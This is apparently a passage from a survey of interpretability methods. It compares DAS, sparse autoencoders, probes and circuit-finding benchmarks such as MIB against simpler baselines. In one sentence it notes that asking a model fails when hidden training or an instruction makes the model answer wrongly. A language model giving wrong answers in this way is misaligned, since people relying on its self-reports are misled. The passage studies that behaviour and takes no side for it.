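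One team added non-linear steps to DAS to locate variables. The simpler of its two methods scored 84, 70 and 72 on a city's continent, country and language in Llama, compared with 75, 58 and 63 for ordinary DAS. It scored 53 on the carried digit, about the same as DAS. Arad and colleagues cite the result of Sutter and colleagues and warn that such methods might learn the variable themselves, so some of the improvement may not come from the language model.

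### Comparisons with simple baselines

A method can do much better than chance and still be no more useful than a simpler one. In MIB, sparse autoencoder features did no better than the neurons they were meant to clarify. The comparison with DAS is less fair to autoencoders, because DAS can use examples of a variable to construct new directions for it, whereas an autoencoder learns its features without information about which variable researchers will look for. The comparison with neurons is fairer, because MIB selected the best neurons and the best autoencoder features in the same way, using the same examples.

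Sparse autoencoders have also done badly at changing what a model writes. Mueller and colleagues point to AxBench, a benchmark for steering models by changing their activations, in which autoencoders struggled to compete with simple methods. This weakens the argument that autoencoder features must be the model's own units because they are easy to label. It doesn't show that the features are meaningless, and a list of them may still help a researcher think of a hypothesis, such as an intermediate step through Texas, that other methods then test.

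For prediction, the simplest baseline is often to ask the model. Asking did at least as well as the propositional probes of Feng and colleagues, except when an instruction or hidden training made the model answer wrongly. Other useful baselines for a probe are the inputs alone and an untrained network, as in the base-digit study.

Process accounts need baselines as well. Nikankin and colleagues compared the neurons selected by their rules with the same number of other neurons, and MIB compares circuits with random ones. A comparable baseline for an algorithm would be another algorithm that is equally short and also solves the task, because an algorithm can give the right answers to ordinary problems even if the network doesn't use it.

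### Tests that can compare the two kinds of account

Selectivity compares probes, and CPR and CMD compare methods for finding circuits. These metrics can't show whether a state account is better than a process account, because a selectivity of 30 points and a faithfulness of 0.8 measure different things. MIB's track for variables tests states and processes together, but every method in it has to use the algorithm that the benchmark provides. Its scores therefore rank ways of locating variables, and a low score could mean that the method is poor or that the algorithm is wrong.

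Interchange interventions can compare two accounts that predict different outputs for the same swap. In the earlier example, an algorithm that places a + b at the chosen activations predicts 11, while one that places b + c there predicts 8. A list of states alone predicts no output, because it leaves out what later layers do with those states. With an unlabeled circuit, a researcher can predict the output only by running the network's own calculations. Predicting it by hand requires knowing both what the activations represent and what operations later layers perform on them.

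A more direct comparison would be to give people either a state account or a process account of the same model and ask them to predict its answers to new inputs and its reaction to the same edits. People would probably predict better with the circuit for the two networks that store "Dallas is in Texas or in Ohio" differently, and with the state account for questions about hundreds of Texan cities. Wang's compute-matched design already compares written steps with activations in a similar way.

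Such a contest would need to limit the length of each account or the time people have to use it, because otherwise a printout of every matrix in the network would win.
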